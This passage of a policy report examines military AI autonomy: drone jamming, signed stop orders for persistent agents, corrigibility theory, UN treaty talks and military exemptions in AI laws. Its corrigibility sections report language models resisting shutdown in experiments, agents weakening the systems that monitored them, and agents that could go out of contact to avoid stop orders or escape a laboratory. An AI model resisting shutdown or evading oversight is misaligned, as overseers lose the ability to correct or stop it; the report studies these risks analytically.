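| Cable, Russian, up to 20 km | 80% | Babenko, from intercepted Russian radio |
| Terminal guidance | 70–80% | CSIS, March 2025 |
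| Terminal guidance, test range | Two hits in up to three tries, by six of seven makers | Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, September 2026 |

Jajcay's rate falls to between 20% and 30% if it includes missions that his team called off before launch. The 70–80% figure counts any strike on a tank or trench as a hit and may leave out drones that never got close enough to lock on. Still, based on his count, jamming alone seems to account for much of the gap between the radio and terminal-guidance figures.

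In the ministry's test, each drone had to fly 2 kilometers, pick out a moving armored vehicle from at least 500 meters and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. A drone that hits half the time would pass half the time, so one maker's pass is weak evidence. If all seven makers' drones had been that unreliable, there would have been only a 1-in-16 chance of six or more passing. The ministry did not mention jamming in its description of the test. It also reported that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of 2026 and that a person still decides on each strike.

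That decision now sometimes comes long before the explosion, and the period when an attack cannot be recalled may soon grow from a minute to hours. Rozouvan (2026), citing a defense source, reported in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* that Ukraine fired more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions into Russia in three months of 2026 and that most of the strikes used AI guidance. The Hornet can fly more than 200 kilometers. Some long-range Ukrainian drones navigate without satellites by comparing the roads and rivers below them with stored images, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026). Kryzhanivska (2026) reported in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russia struck Kyiv on December 2 with drones that guide themselves, and that some Russian designs can also find and choose targets without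 an operator.

### What to do when no message arrives

Engineers have to decide in advance what a machine does when it receives no signal. Suppose an army launches 100 drones, the enemy jams 80, and 40% of the attacks that go ahead hit their targets.

If the drones abort when they lose their link, only the 20 still connected attack. They score 8 hits, and the commander can recall any of them. If the drones continue without a link, all 100 attack and score 40 hits, but the commander cannot recall 80 of them.

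The extra 32 hits are worth having unless the commander learns after launch that the attack should stop, for example because of a ceasefire or because the vehicles belong to an ally. The same 80 drones then score 32 hits on things they should have spared. If this happens in one mission out of 100, aborting on silence is the better rule only if a wrong hit does more than 99 times as much harm as a right hit does good. If it happens in one mission out of five, the threshold falls to four times.

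The first case is more realistic for a drone that flies for ten minutes at the front, so armies understandably choose to continue. The answer changes for a machine that works alone for a month, because a ceasefire could begin in that time and one wrong strike could restart the war.

The enemy also responds to the rule for what drones do when they lose contact with their operators. If the drones abort, the enemy can stop them whenever it likes by jamming, so it will jam more. If they continue, jamming protects the enemy less, and an enemy who wants a ceasefire to hold has a reason to switch off its jammers and let the recall through. It has that reason only if it knows about the ceasefire and trusts that a recall is coming.

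### Signed orders and built-in limits

Armies can reduce the drawbacks of either rule, most directly with a *signed stop order*. The commander's side keeps a secret key that signs messages, and the machine carries a matching public key that can only check signatures, so an enemy who captures the machine learns nothing that would help forge an order. A date and serial number in each message let the machine reject an old stop order that the enemy has recorded and sent again. Signatures prevent forgery as long as the secret key stays secret, but they cannot ensure that an order reaches the machine.

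Engineers can make the machine stop unless it receives a signed permission to go on. Suppose each permission lasts six hours. If the owner stops sending permissions, the machine stops within six hours, even if every other message fails. But an enemy who blocks its messages for six hours stops it too. With permissions that last a week, the machine can withstand a week of jamming but could also go on fighting a week into a ceasefire. Designers can choose how long permissions last, but any increase in resistance to jamming equally increases how long the machine might keep fighting after its owner tries to stop it.

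*Time limits* also work without any messages, and a small drone's battery life sets one automatically. They are simple and dependable, but the commander has to set them before knowing how the mission will go. *Geographic limits* keep a machine inside an area. The machine has to know where it is, which is hard when the enemy jams or falsifies satellite signals, although matching the ground against stored images helps. *Mission bounds* restrict the kind of target, the number of attacks or the actions a machine may take. They depend on the machine recognizing what it sees, and CSIS notes that both armies use decoys and camouflage that makers have to keep retraining their software to detect.

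All these limits reduce the damage a machine can do while out of contact, and together they come close to meeting Directive 3000.09's requirement that a weapon keep to its commander's intended time and area. But a machine out of contact cannot receive news of a ceasefire, so a drone that is inside its zone, within its time limit and aimed at a permitted kind of tank will still attack that tank an hour after the ceasefire begins.

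### Agents that have to survive removal

The problem is hardest for software agents in an enemy's network. A drone has to resist jamming only until it explodes, but the agent in the air-defense network has to survive a month of attempts to remove it. Removal by the enemy and shutdown by its owner would both stop the agent before its work is done. To be corrigible, it has to accept its owner's shutdown even while it resists the enemy's attempts to remove it.

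In principle, signed orders solve this problem because the agent stops only for a valid signature. In practice, the owner has to reach the agent without revealing it to the enemy. Suppose each message has a 1% chance of exposing the agent. If its permission had to be renewed every six hours, it would need about 120 messages over a month and have a 70% chance of being discovered. Weekly renewal would take four messages and cut that chance to about 4%, but the owner might have to wait a week for the agent to stop. Physical limits are also weaker for a program on the enemy's computer, because it has no battery to run out and no physical boundary, such as a coastline, to stay behind, and the enemy controls the clock it reads.

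An agent that copies itself is also harder to stop. If 50 copies are running and each has a 95% chance of receiving the stop order, the chance that all of them stop is only about 8%. For a 95% chance of stopping them all, each copy would need a 99.9% chance of receiving the order.

Stopping an agent also does not undo the damage it has done. An owner who shuts down an agent halfway through disabling a power station's controls may leave the station in a worse state than if the agent had finished or never started. A ceasefire might require the agent to keep running so that it can repair what it broke and report what it did.

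### What the formal work on shutdown has solved

Researchers have studied a simpler version of this problem for more than a decade, with no enemy in it. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, gives the four requirements that Nate Soares and three co-authors set out in their 2015 paper *Corrigibility*. An agent should:

- tolerate or assist its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
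- not manipulate or deceive them;
- tend to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, that break;
- preserve their ability to correct it as it changes.

Each of these requirements becomes harder to meet behind enemy lines. An agent that hides from a network's administrators deceives people as part of its job, but it must never deceive its owner. To repair a broken shutdown button, it would have to get back in touch with its owner when silence is safer. According to *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt later added that an agent should keep people informed enough to know when to shut it down, and that shutting it down should do no harm. An owner cannot know that an agent has strayed into a hospital's computers unless the agent reports where it is, and the enemy could notice each report.

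The *off-switch game*, published by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, is the main argument that shutdown need not be a problem. Suppose a machine's move would help its owner by 10 with 90% probability and harm the owner by 20 otherwise. Making the move at once is worth 7 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. Waiting for the owner is worth 9 on average, because the owner knows whether the move would help and switches the machine off if it wouldn't. The machine does best to let its owner control the off switch, because the owner's decision reflects information the machine lacks.

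This works only if the machine already wants what its owner wants, and *Corrigibility Transformation* calls achieving that a difficult open problem. The result can also fail when the owner has only partial information or when an enemy can forge stop orders. Suppose the enemy forges them in half the cases where the machine's move would help its owner, and only 10 of every 55 stop orders that arrive are genuine. Ignoring a stop order is then worth about 4.5 on average, and obeying it is worth 0. Once the enemy forges orders in more than about 22% of those cases, even a machine that fully shares its owner's aims does best to ignore every stop order, including the real ones.

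Signatures solve this problem, because a machine that can trust every stop order has good reason to obey it. But they do not help if the enemy blocks every genuine order. The machine then learns nothing from the silence, and in this example going ahead is still worth 7. A machine that reasons this way continues when it receives no order, as most armies would want, so its owner cannot stop it while orders are blocked.

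The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a more pessimistic result. If an agent's choices satisfy six assumptions and it prefers the outcome in which it keeps running, it will reliably try to prevent anyone from pressing its shutdown button. One of the assumptions is that the agent cares only about outcomes, not about whether it tampered with the button to get them. Thorstad doubts that this result shows shutdown to be hard in general. He compares an agent to his dog, which generally prefers to eat what it finds on the ground but prefers to drop it when he asks. A military agent could likewise prefer to keep running in general but prefer to stop once it has a signed order. However, a dog that expects the command can run out of earshot. An agent that expects a stop order could similarly go out of contact, and behind enemy lines it would have a legitimate reason to do so.

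Thornley's own remedy is an agent that has preferences only between courses of events that last equally long. Because it has no preference between a longer run and a shorter one, it won't give up anything to avoid being shut down. *Corrigibility Transformation* objects that this can make the agent perform worse and doesn't guarantee corrigibility. For an army, the more basic problem is that the agent also won't give up anything to stop the enemy from disabling it.

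The alternative is an agent that places a high value on surviving enemy attack but none on surviving a shutdown by its owner. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) shows how hard it would be to build this with a single reward. It proves that no single reward can make an agent that simply maximizes the total over time meet all five of the corrigibility requirements it draws from Soares and his co-authors across a broad class of situations. The proof leaves open designs that keep several objectives separate and rank obedience above the mission. Commanders give human soldiers roughly that ranking, and soldiers mostly follow it.

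### Whether current AI systems accept shutdown

Today's language models do not weigh outcomes exactly, as the agents in the theory do, so experiments matter as much as the theory. Jeremy Schlatter and two colleagues gave thirteen models a series of math problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut them down. The three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, found a way to keep working between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Even when the instruction put shutdown above "literally any other instruction", Grok 4 resisted 2% of the time.

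Thorstad thinks this is weak evidence of danger. The task was harmless, it was one study, and most of the resistance came from a single model. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by telling them exactly how to shut themselves down. The models are also all older than the current ones. He is probably right that clear orders solve most of the problem in a laboratory.

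His reply is less reassuring in a war. These models' only reason to survive was an unfinished list of math problems. Developers of a persistent military agent would train it to treat attempts to stop it as attacks, and then train it to make an exception for its own side's stop order. Testing whether a model learns that exception as firmly as the rule would require presenting the same shutdown twice, once with the owner's signature and once without it. *ShutdownMod* (2026) offers a way to turn any record of an agent's work into a shutdown test, which could be a starting point. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that agents working for the company had weakened the systems that monitored them.

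### Principle and engineering

When no message comes, a machine cannot know whether the enemy blocked an order or nobody sent one, so it must behave the same way in both cases. If it carries on, its owner may be unable to stop it, but if it stops, the enemy can halt it by cutting off its communications. Better signatures and training cannot solve this part of the conflict, because it comes from the enemy's power over the channel. The only solution is a channel the enemy cannot close, such as the fiber-optic cable, but an agent deep in a hostile network has nothing like it.

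How much the loss of recall matters depends on engineering. A drone that locks on from a kilometer away cannot be recalled for about a minute, and few commanders would give up most of their hits to keep that option. An agent with weekly permissions could be beyond recall for a week. Permissions that expire sooner shorten that period, and a force that accepts a greater risk of discovery can shorten it further. Training an agent to resist its enemies and reliably obey its owner is also an engineering problem. Nobody has solved it yet, but nothing in the theory rules out a solution.

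The choice of rule therefore belongs to commanders and governments, and two powers could in principle agree on it. A treaty might require every agent to stop after 24 hours without a signed permission. Forces defending their own networks could easily accept this because they can always reach their agents, but attacking forces would lose the long, quiet missions they most want agents for. Each side would also have to trust the other not to change its agents' time limit after an inspection, which would be as easy as changing Project Griffin's thresholds.

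## What the UN talks and the US–China summits show about accepting limits

Governments have spent more than twelve years trying to agree on a simpler rule, one for weapons that pick and attack their own targets. Parties to the CCW first discussed such weapons in Geneva in 2014. In 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts, in practice a meeting of diplomats open to every party, which began work in 2017. By 2019 they had agreed on eleven guiding principles that did not require any government to change its weapons or plans, including that the law of war applies to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for using them.

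They made less progress on anything more specific. In 2021 the group's Belgian chair drafted a fuller report, but India and Cuba in particular objected to most of it, according to SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms and conflict. He had to turn the draft into a summary under his own name, which left that year's review conference little to build on. In 2023 the parties told the group to formulate elements of an "instrument" "without prejudging its nature", which could mean anything from a treaty to a list of recommendations.

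The Dutch chair did this with a "rolling text" that he revised as the sessions went on. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) gives a definition of autonomous weapons close to the UN's usual one. The definition is provisional, because the group worked on the understanding that nothing was agreed until everything was, so disagreement over any other paragraph could undo it.

Support for negotiating from this text grew quickly. Brazil spoke for 42 countries in September 2025, and a year later the number had passed 70, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, the research arm of Stop Killer Robots. The International Committee of the Red Cross judged in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that the draft captured much of the group's discussions. The group adopted its final report by consensus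 on September 4, its chair told a preparatory meeting, according to a United Nations transcript (2026). American and Russian diplomats had first deleted or weakened widely supported passages, according to Løvold's *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026). Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but his accounts of the drafting are the most detailed available.

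### One objection among 128

Even if each of the CCW's 128 parties had a 99% chance of accepting a proposal, and each decided independently, the chance that none would object would be about 28%. In practice, decisions are not independent, since allies tend to agree, and the states that expect to lose most from a rule are the most likely to object.

The consensus rule covers procedure as well as substance. In the week before the November conference, two annual CCW meetings on mines, booby traps and leftover explosives ended without agendas. Russia wanted observer organizations to speak only at the end of the day and any party to be able to cut them off. Løvold (2026) explains in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that Russia's real target was the European Union, which had often used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. The United States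 opposed Russia's conditions. The dispute did not concern AI, but it nearly kept the parties from discussing autonomous weapons.

A protocol binds only the states that accept it, so Russia could have let the others write their rules and then stayed out. Campaigners can take its veto as a sign that a treaty would put pressure even on states that never join. But the veto isn't strong evidence of how much Russia fears a treaty, because blocking is easy in a body where any member can do it, and Russia also blocked the meetings on booby traps.

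A majority can get around the veto to open negotiations, but the veto could return when the protocol is up for adoption. As Stop Killer Robots (2026) pointed out before the November meeting, Article 8 of the convention lets any party propose a new protocol to the UN Secretary-General, who convenes a negotiating conference open to all states if at least 65 parties agree. The 98 states that the campaign later counted in favor would be more than enough. But Article 8 also requires the conference to adopt a protocol in the same manner as the convention itself, which states adopted by consensus in 1980.

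### The November conference

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on Monday, November 16, 2026, and ended before dawn on Saturday. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations. In a video message, he asked the delegates for a legally binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*).

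Delegates had several plans to choose from. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed a fast negotiation. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the committee on the question, offered a slower one (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Stanciuc reported that the United States proposed its own plan during the conference.

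| Plan | Time | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| Seven states | 25 days of negotiation in 2027 | A draft protocol in 2027 |
| Committee chair | 15 days in 2027 and 15 in 2028 | A draft protocol by 2028 |
| United States | Five more years of talks | Optional guidelines |
| Adopted on November 21 | Until 2028 | An "instrument" whose legal force is undecided |

On the first day Russia objected to the agenda, and delegates had to continue informally. A clear majority still backed the chair's plan early in the week. By Thursday evening, however, delegates had put all its operative parts in square brackets, which usually mark disputed wording. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, gives an almost hour-by-hour account of what happened next.

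On Friday afternoon a new draft used the term "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to explain. The majority then made a series of concessions. The framework protocol became a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", and then the same instrument without the presumption. At about two in the morning the draft mandate was for states to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", the phrase that Guterres had used. By half past three the draft contained neither, and the mandate was to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

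The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided, called the result a significant step forward in a press release reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a significant achievement but allowed that the glass might be half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Campaigners called the mandate watered down. Since 2023, the parties have moved from writing elements of an instrument to writing the instrument itself. That is some progress, but they have still not decided whether it will be binding, and any one of them can prevent that.

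Accounts of the American role also differ. Løvold blames Russia and the United States together. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) cites diplomats who told the Guardian that Russia was stalling in bad faith while American delegates looked for a text that everyone could accept. Both accounts can be true, because the United States did not hold up the agenda but wanted voluntary guidelines. Even if Russia had changed its position on Friday night, the talks would probably not have produced a binding mandate.

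EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules, according to Stanciuc. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany wanted an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol. A year earlier, both countries had joined a working paper to the CCW (2025) in which more than 40 states backed the rolling text as a basis for negotiation. Their positions were consistent because that paper concerned an instrument whose nature was still undecided. Counts of states "ready to negotiate" therefore include some that may not want a treaty.

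### Reasons for refusing

Russia presents itself as a defender of the CCW. It voted against a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in 2024, saying in the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024) that the resolution was meant to undermine the Geneva talks. Two years later, Russia stopped those talks from becoming a negotiation. These positions are consistent if Russia values the CCW for the veto it provides. Russia also maintains that the existing law of war is sufficient, which would make a new treaty unnecessary.

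American officials under both parties have opposed a treaty, though their reasons have changed. The Biden administration preferred good practice at home and feared that binding rules would hinder legitimate and even life-saving uses of the technology in countries that obeyed them, as the State Department told Breaking Defense (2023). An earlier American statement, *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), emphasized legal reviews, with lawyers advising regularly during a weapon's development. At the March 2026 session, several states asked for human judgment and control throughout a weapon's life, but American diplomats would not accept fixed thresholds that could constrain operations, according to *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) from the Lieber Institute, a center on the law of war at the US Military Academy.

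The Trump administration objects to the whole idea of international rules for military AI. In 2025 the United States voted against a resolution in the General Assembly's disarmament committee that would mainly lead to a three-day meeting to exchange views. It had supported a similar text in 2024. This time its delegation warned of an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" toward global governance, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports. The vote has more bearing on general agents than anything in the CCW, because the resolution covered all military AI, not only weapons. An administration that objects to a three-day meeting would presumably object more strongly to a rule on how long an agent may run.

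China's position is less clear. The Guardian listed it among the states that expressed support or willingness for a new protocol in November. But in a 2018 position paper, China limited its concern to lethal weapons that act without human control throughout the task, cannot be stopped once started, kill regardless of circumstances and targets, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. A protocol on those terms might not ban any weapon then being developed. A drone with a working off switch would fall outside it, even if the drone chose its targets freely. China can therefore support a treaty in Geneva without giving up any program, and while Russia blocks the talks, China does not have to show what terms it would accept.

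India has long called a binding treaty premature and wants discussion to stay in the CCW, where it has a veto. In 2023 it voted against the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, alongside Russia. States other than the big AI powers also matter to a weapons treaty. With a large army and a growing drone industry, India has its own reasons to keep its options open, whatever the United States and China do.

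### The votes in New York

General Assembly resolutions aren't binding, but members can vote on them, so the record shows positions that are hidden when a body decides by consensus. The First Committee, where every UN member can vote on disarmament, has taken up autonomous weapons four times. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group, publishes the tallies.

| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | China, India, Russia or the US among those against | What the resolution sought |
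|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Russia, India | A UN report on states' views |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Russia | Consultations in New York |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Russia, US | Completion of the draft elements, "with a view to future negotiation" |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Russia, US | An advance to negotiations |

The number of votes in favor has hardly changed, but the resolutions have become much more demanding. In 2023 governments voted for a report, and in 2026 they voted to start negotiations. Stop Killer Robots (2025) quoted the third resolution while urging states to go further at the Review Conference, and the next resolution did go further without losing votes.

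Opposition among the major powers has shifted. India voted no in 2023 and has not done so since. The United States moved the other way, voting no on October 29, 2026 with Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel. China abstained in 2023 and has never voted no.

Still, the 163 votes overstate how many states would accept a treaty. France, Germany, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey were not among the five opponents in October, but they resisted a binding protocol three weeks later. The resolution called for negotiations on "an instrument", which even a government that wants voluntary guidelines can support. The number of states that would sign a strict treaty is probably closer to the 98 that Stop Killer Robots counted in Geneva.

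### What the major powers have accepted

The United States has written down limits of its own. In February 2023 it issued a political declaration on military AI, a public promise without legal force, which more than 50 states have endorsed. The declaration calls for military AI to have explicit, well-defined uses, and for armed forces to test it throughout its life and be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Much of this comes from Pentagon policy. Russia and China have not endorsed the declaration.

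Taken literally, the declaration limits general agents more than any draft in Geneva, because it covers all military AI. An agent that finds its own way through an enemy's network for a month hardly has a well-defined use, and its owner may be unable to deactivate it. However, no one checks whether the endorsing states comply, and the United States can develop ECHOTRIBBLE, the Army's planned attack agent, without formally withdrawing its endorsement.

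The same month, the Netherlands hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). About 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed its call to action. The organizers had not invited Russia. At the second summit, in Seoul in 2024, a similar number endorsed a more detailed "blueprint for action", but China did not. India endorsed neither document. At the third, held in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and the United States and China declined.

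The major powers' support shrank as the texts became more specific, though the added detail isn't the only possible cause. The American government changed between the second summit and the third, and the new one dislikes international AI rules in general. But China's refusal in Seoul came before that change, which suggests that the first document was easy to accept partly because its language was general.

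The clearest limit that the United States and China have both accepted concerns nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on November 16, 2024, and both governments' written accounts say they affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They signed no treaty, arranged no inspections and did not define control. It isn't clear whether the statement would rule out, for example, software that detects an attack and recommends a launch.

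The promise was also easy to make, since neither government is known to want a machine to take that decision and no leader gains by giving it up. But the United States would not make the same promise to everyone. The first version of its political declaration included a commitment to human control in nuclear decisions, and the final version, issued in November 2023, left it out. In 2025 Mexico and other states proposed a UN resolution to keep human control in the systems that govern nuclear weapons. It passed by 115 votes to 8, with the United States and other nuclear-armed states voting against, according to TRANSCEND's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems*. American officials seem more willing to make this commitment jointly with a rival than to accept a text written by non-nuclear states.

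### Trump and Xi in autumn 2026

Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI twice in the autumn of 2026. After their September summit, the United States announced a US–China dialogue on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). They met again in Shenzhen in November, the same week as the Geneva conference, and the two governments described that meeting differently.

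| Meeting | In a government's published account | Only in officials' remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Both governments: people keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | |
| Trump and Xi, September 2026 | United States: an AI dialogue and a channel for incidents | |
| Trump and Xi, November 2026 | China: the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" | Trump: some "joint guardrails" are needed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent: people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI |

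Bessent's version of the commitment would cover targeting, planning and cyber operations, and would rule out much of what the Army hopes to do by loosening its agents' guardrails. But neither side included it in a written statement, as Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.) Trump gave no details of the guardrails, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

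According to Bot Mutiny's summary, American diplomats in Geneva mentioned that the two leaders had discussed human control over autonomous weapons, but the diplomats still resisted a binding text. That is some reason for caution about Bessent's remark. If the United States had promised China to keep people involved in every military decision made with AI, a treaty requiring the same for weapons alone would have added few restrictions. Its diplomats may have wanted to keep the promise bilateral, as with nuclear weapons, or the United States may not have made the promise Bessent implied.

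### From weapons to general agents

The CCW has produced rules that all the major powers accepted. In 1995 its parties banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely, and the United States, Russia, China and India have all joined the ban. It still allowed the lasers armies most wanted, those for measuring distances and guiding bombs, and soldiers had other ways to fight an enemy they could not blind. A ban on general agents would need a similar boundary between what is banned and what armies can keep, and the talks on autonomous weapons suggest that drawing one would be difficult.

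Diplomats have been able to base their definition of an autonomous weapon on a definite event, the moment when it attacks a target, but no similar event separates a general agent from an AI service. Since the difference is partly how long a program may run, a treaty would need to set a limit in hours or days. The United States refuses fixed thresholds for human control in the Geneva talks, and the rule that an agent must stop after 24 hours without a signed permission is such a threshold.

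General agents are also worth more than the weapons under discussion. A drone that chooses its own targets is useful only in a fight, but a general agent could also design weapons, run supply lines and do civilian work. In the game described earlier, a state gets 4 if it deploys agents alone and 3 if both sides restrain themselves. Suppose the wider uses raise the 4 to 5. When *L*, the expected loss from accidents, is 2.5, a state must now be more than 50% sure that its rival will hold back before restraint is the better choice, up from 25%. When *L* is 2 or less, deploying is at least as good even if the rival is certain to hold back, so losses between 1 and 2 no longer allow a deal, as they did before.

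The risk of losing control, however, gives the US and China a reason to cooperate, because an agent that escaped from a laboratory in one country could damage networks in the other. Few people worry about drones in this way, since their batteries run out. In the game, fear of a rival's accidents does not make a state give up its own agents, but it gives each state a reason to help the other keep control by warning it of incidents and perhaps by sharing methods for stopping an agent. The incident channel announced in September is an arrangement of that kind, and it requires neither army to give anything up.

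The two governments' own texts also overlap on the need to be able to stop a weapon. China's 2018 paper listed features of the weapons it was concerned about, including that nobody can stop them and that they learn beyond what people expect. The American declaration asks for the ability to deactivate a system that misbehaves. Neither government wrote these passages with general agents in mind, but both passages describe the failure that a restriction on agents is meant to prevent. A shared statement that armed forces must always be able to stop their agents looks achievable, since only two governments would have to agree on it, not 128.

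Whether it would limit anything depends on what "able to stop" means. If an officer only has to choose the target and set an end date before launch, ECHOTRIBBLE and nearly every system the two armies are working on would comply. If a person must be able to reach the agent and halt it within a day, the quiet missions inside enemy networks would have to end. China's phrase "always under human control" would fit either reading.

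## Military and national security exemptions in AI laws and treaties

A government can also accept a rule on AI but exempt its own armed forces. A state that did this with a restriction on AI agents would still be a holdout. Most existing AI rules exempt military use in some way, even in Europe, where many governments want a treaty on autonomous weapons. The wording of a military exemption determines how much civilian technology it also covers.

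### The word "exclusively" in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans some uses of AI and sets duties for companies that make or use many other AI systems. Article 2(3) exempts systems "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a ministry or a private contractor runs them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, did not change Article 2(3).

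The exemption covers selling a system in the EU, putting it into service and using it. It applies "where and in so far" as the purpose is exclusively military, so the same program can be exempt in one buyer's hands and regulated in another's. The EU AI Act's *Recital 24*, one of the explanatory notes that guide courts but do not bind them, shows how this works. Take a program that finds people in drone video:

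- If a company sells it only to an army, the Act does not apply.
- If the army lends it to a rescue team after a flood, the Act applies to that use, and the team must make sure the program complies.
- If the company sells it to armies and rescue teams alike, the company must comply.
- If an army buys the civilian version, its own use is exempt, even if it modifies the program.

The word "exclusively" therefore restricts companies much more than armies, because a company loses the exemption once it sells the same system to civilians, while an army keeps the exemption whatever system it buys.

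The paragraph also exempts only AI *systems*, meaning finished products. The Act regulates general-purpose AI *models*, such as the one behind ChatGPT, separately. The exemption for scientific research covers both systems and models, according to the text from the Council of the EU. A company that sells a general model in the EU therefore seems to keep its duties for the model even if armies also use it. It must document how it developed the model, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. If training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, it must also notify the Commission and keep the model safe and secure, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* explains.

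### The Council of Europe's two exemptions

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened its own AI treaty for signature in 2024. Under Article 3, a country need not apply the treaty to activities related to protecting its national security, but those activities must still respect international law and the country's democratic institutions. Article 3 excludes matters of national defense entirely. In its commentary on the treaty, the Council of Europe (2024) explains that the drafters took the defense exclusion from the organization's founding statute, and that other international law still covers military AI.

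If a domestic intelligence agency used an AI agent to read suspects' messages, its government would not have to apply the treaty but would still have to follow human rights law. The treaty sets no such condition for an army using an agent in an enemy's network. The treaty's "related to" is also a looser test than the EU's "exclusively", though the commentary narrows it by keeping systems with both security and other uses under the treaty insofar as their makers intend them for the other uses.

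### American and Chinese rules

The United States has relied mostly on orders to its own agencies and promises from companies. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued rules for how federal agencies use AI, but exempted national security systems. US law defines these systems by what they do, such as gathering intelligence, commanding forces or operating weapons, and excludes routine business. The rules therefore cover a program that calculates soldiers' pay but not one that chooses targets.

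A June 2026 executive order requires agencies to develop a classified test of how well private companies' models can carry out cyberattacks and similar tasks, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). The NSA belongs to the Department of War and spies on foreign networks, so it has its own uses for the models it selects for special handling.

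The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of six AI companies signed in September 2026, has no legal force. It calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, outside audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) mentions no clause on defense, and a pledge about companies' own conduct hardly needs one. The companies also agreed to ensure that their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways, but an agent that broke into a foreign network on the Army's orders would be doing what its users intended.

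California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2025, requires developers of the largest models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, such as a model escaping its developer's control or carrying out a major cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

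China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they do not need a military exemption. They do not cover a company or institute that builds a model without offering it to the public, even if it supplies the model to the army. China's Data Security Law leaves rules on military data to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces.

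| Instrument | Who or what is exempt | Test | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | AI systems for military, defense or national security purposes | The purpose is exclusively one of these | Seller or user at first, then national authorities and courts |
| Council of Europe treaty, national security | Activities that protect a country's security interests | They relate to those interests and respect international law | Each government |
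| Council of Europe treaty, defense | Matters of national defense | They relate to defense | Each government |
| US rules for federal agencies, 2025 | National security systems | The system's function | The agency that runs the system |
| US executive order, June 2026 | Models below the threshold | A classified test of cyber abilities | The NSA director, after consulting other officials |
| White House accord, 2026 | The government, since only the companies made commitments | None | The companies |
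| California's frontier AI law | Lawful federal activity and conflicting federal contracts | Lawfulness, or strict conflict | Developers at first, then the state attorney general and courts |
| China's generative AI measures | Anyone who offers no service to the public | Whether the public can use it | Chinese regulators |

No foreign government has a say in any of these decisions, except that an EU dispute could reach the EU's own court. The lack of a foreign say does little harm in a law that protects a country's consumers, but in a rule meant to reassure a rival it would matter more than the wording of the test, because the rival would have to trust each army's judgment of its own programs.

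### Why governments insist on exemptions

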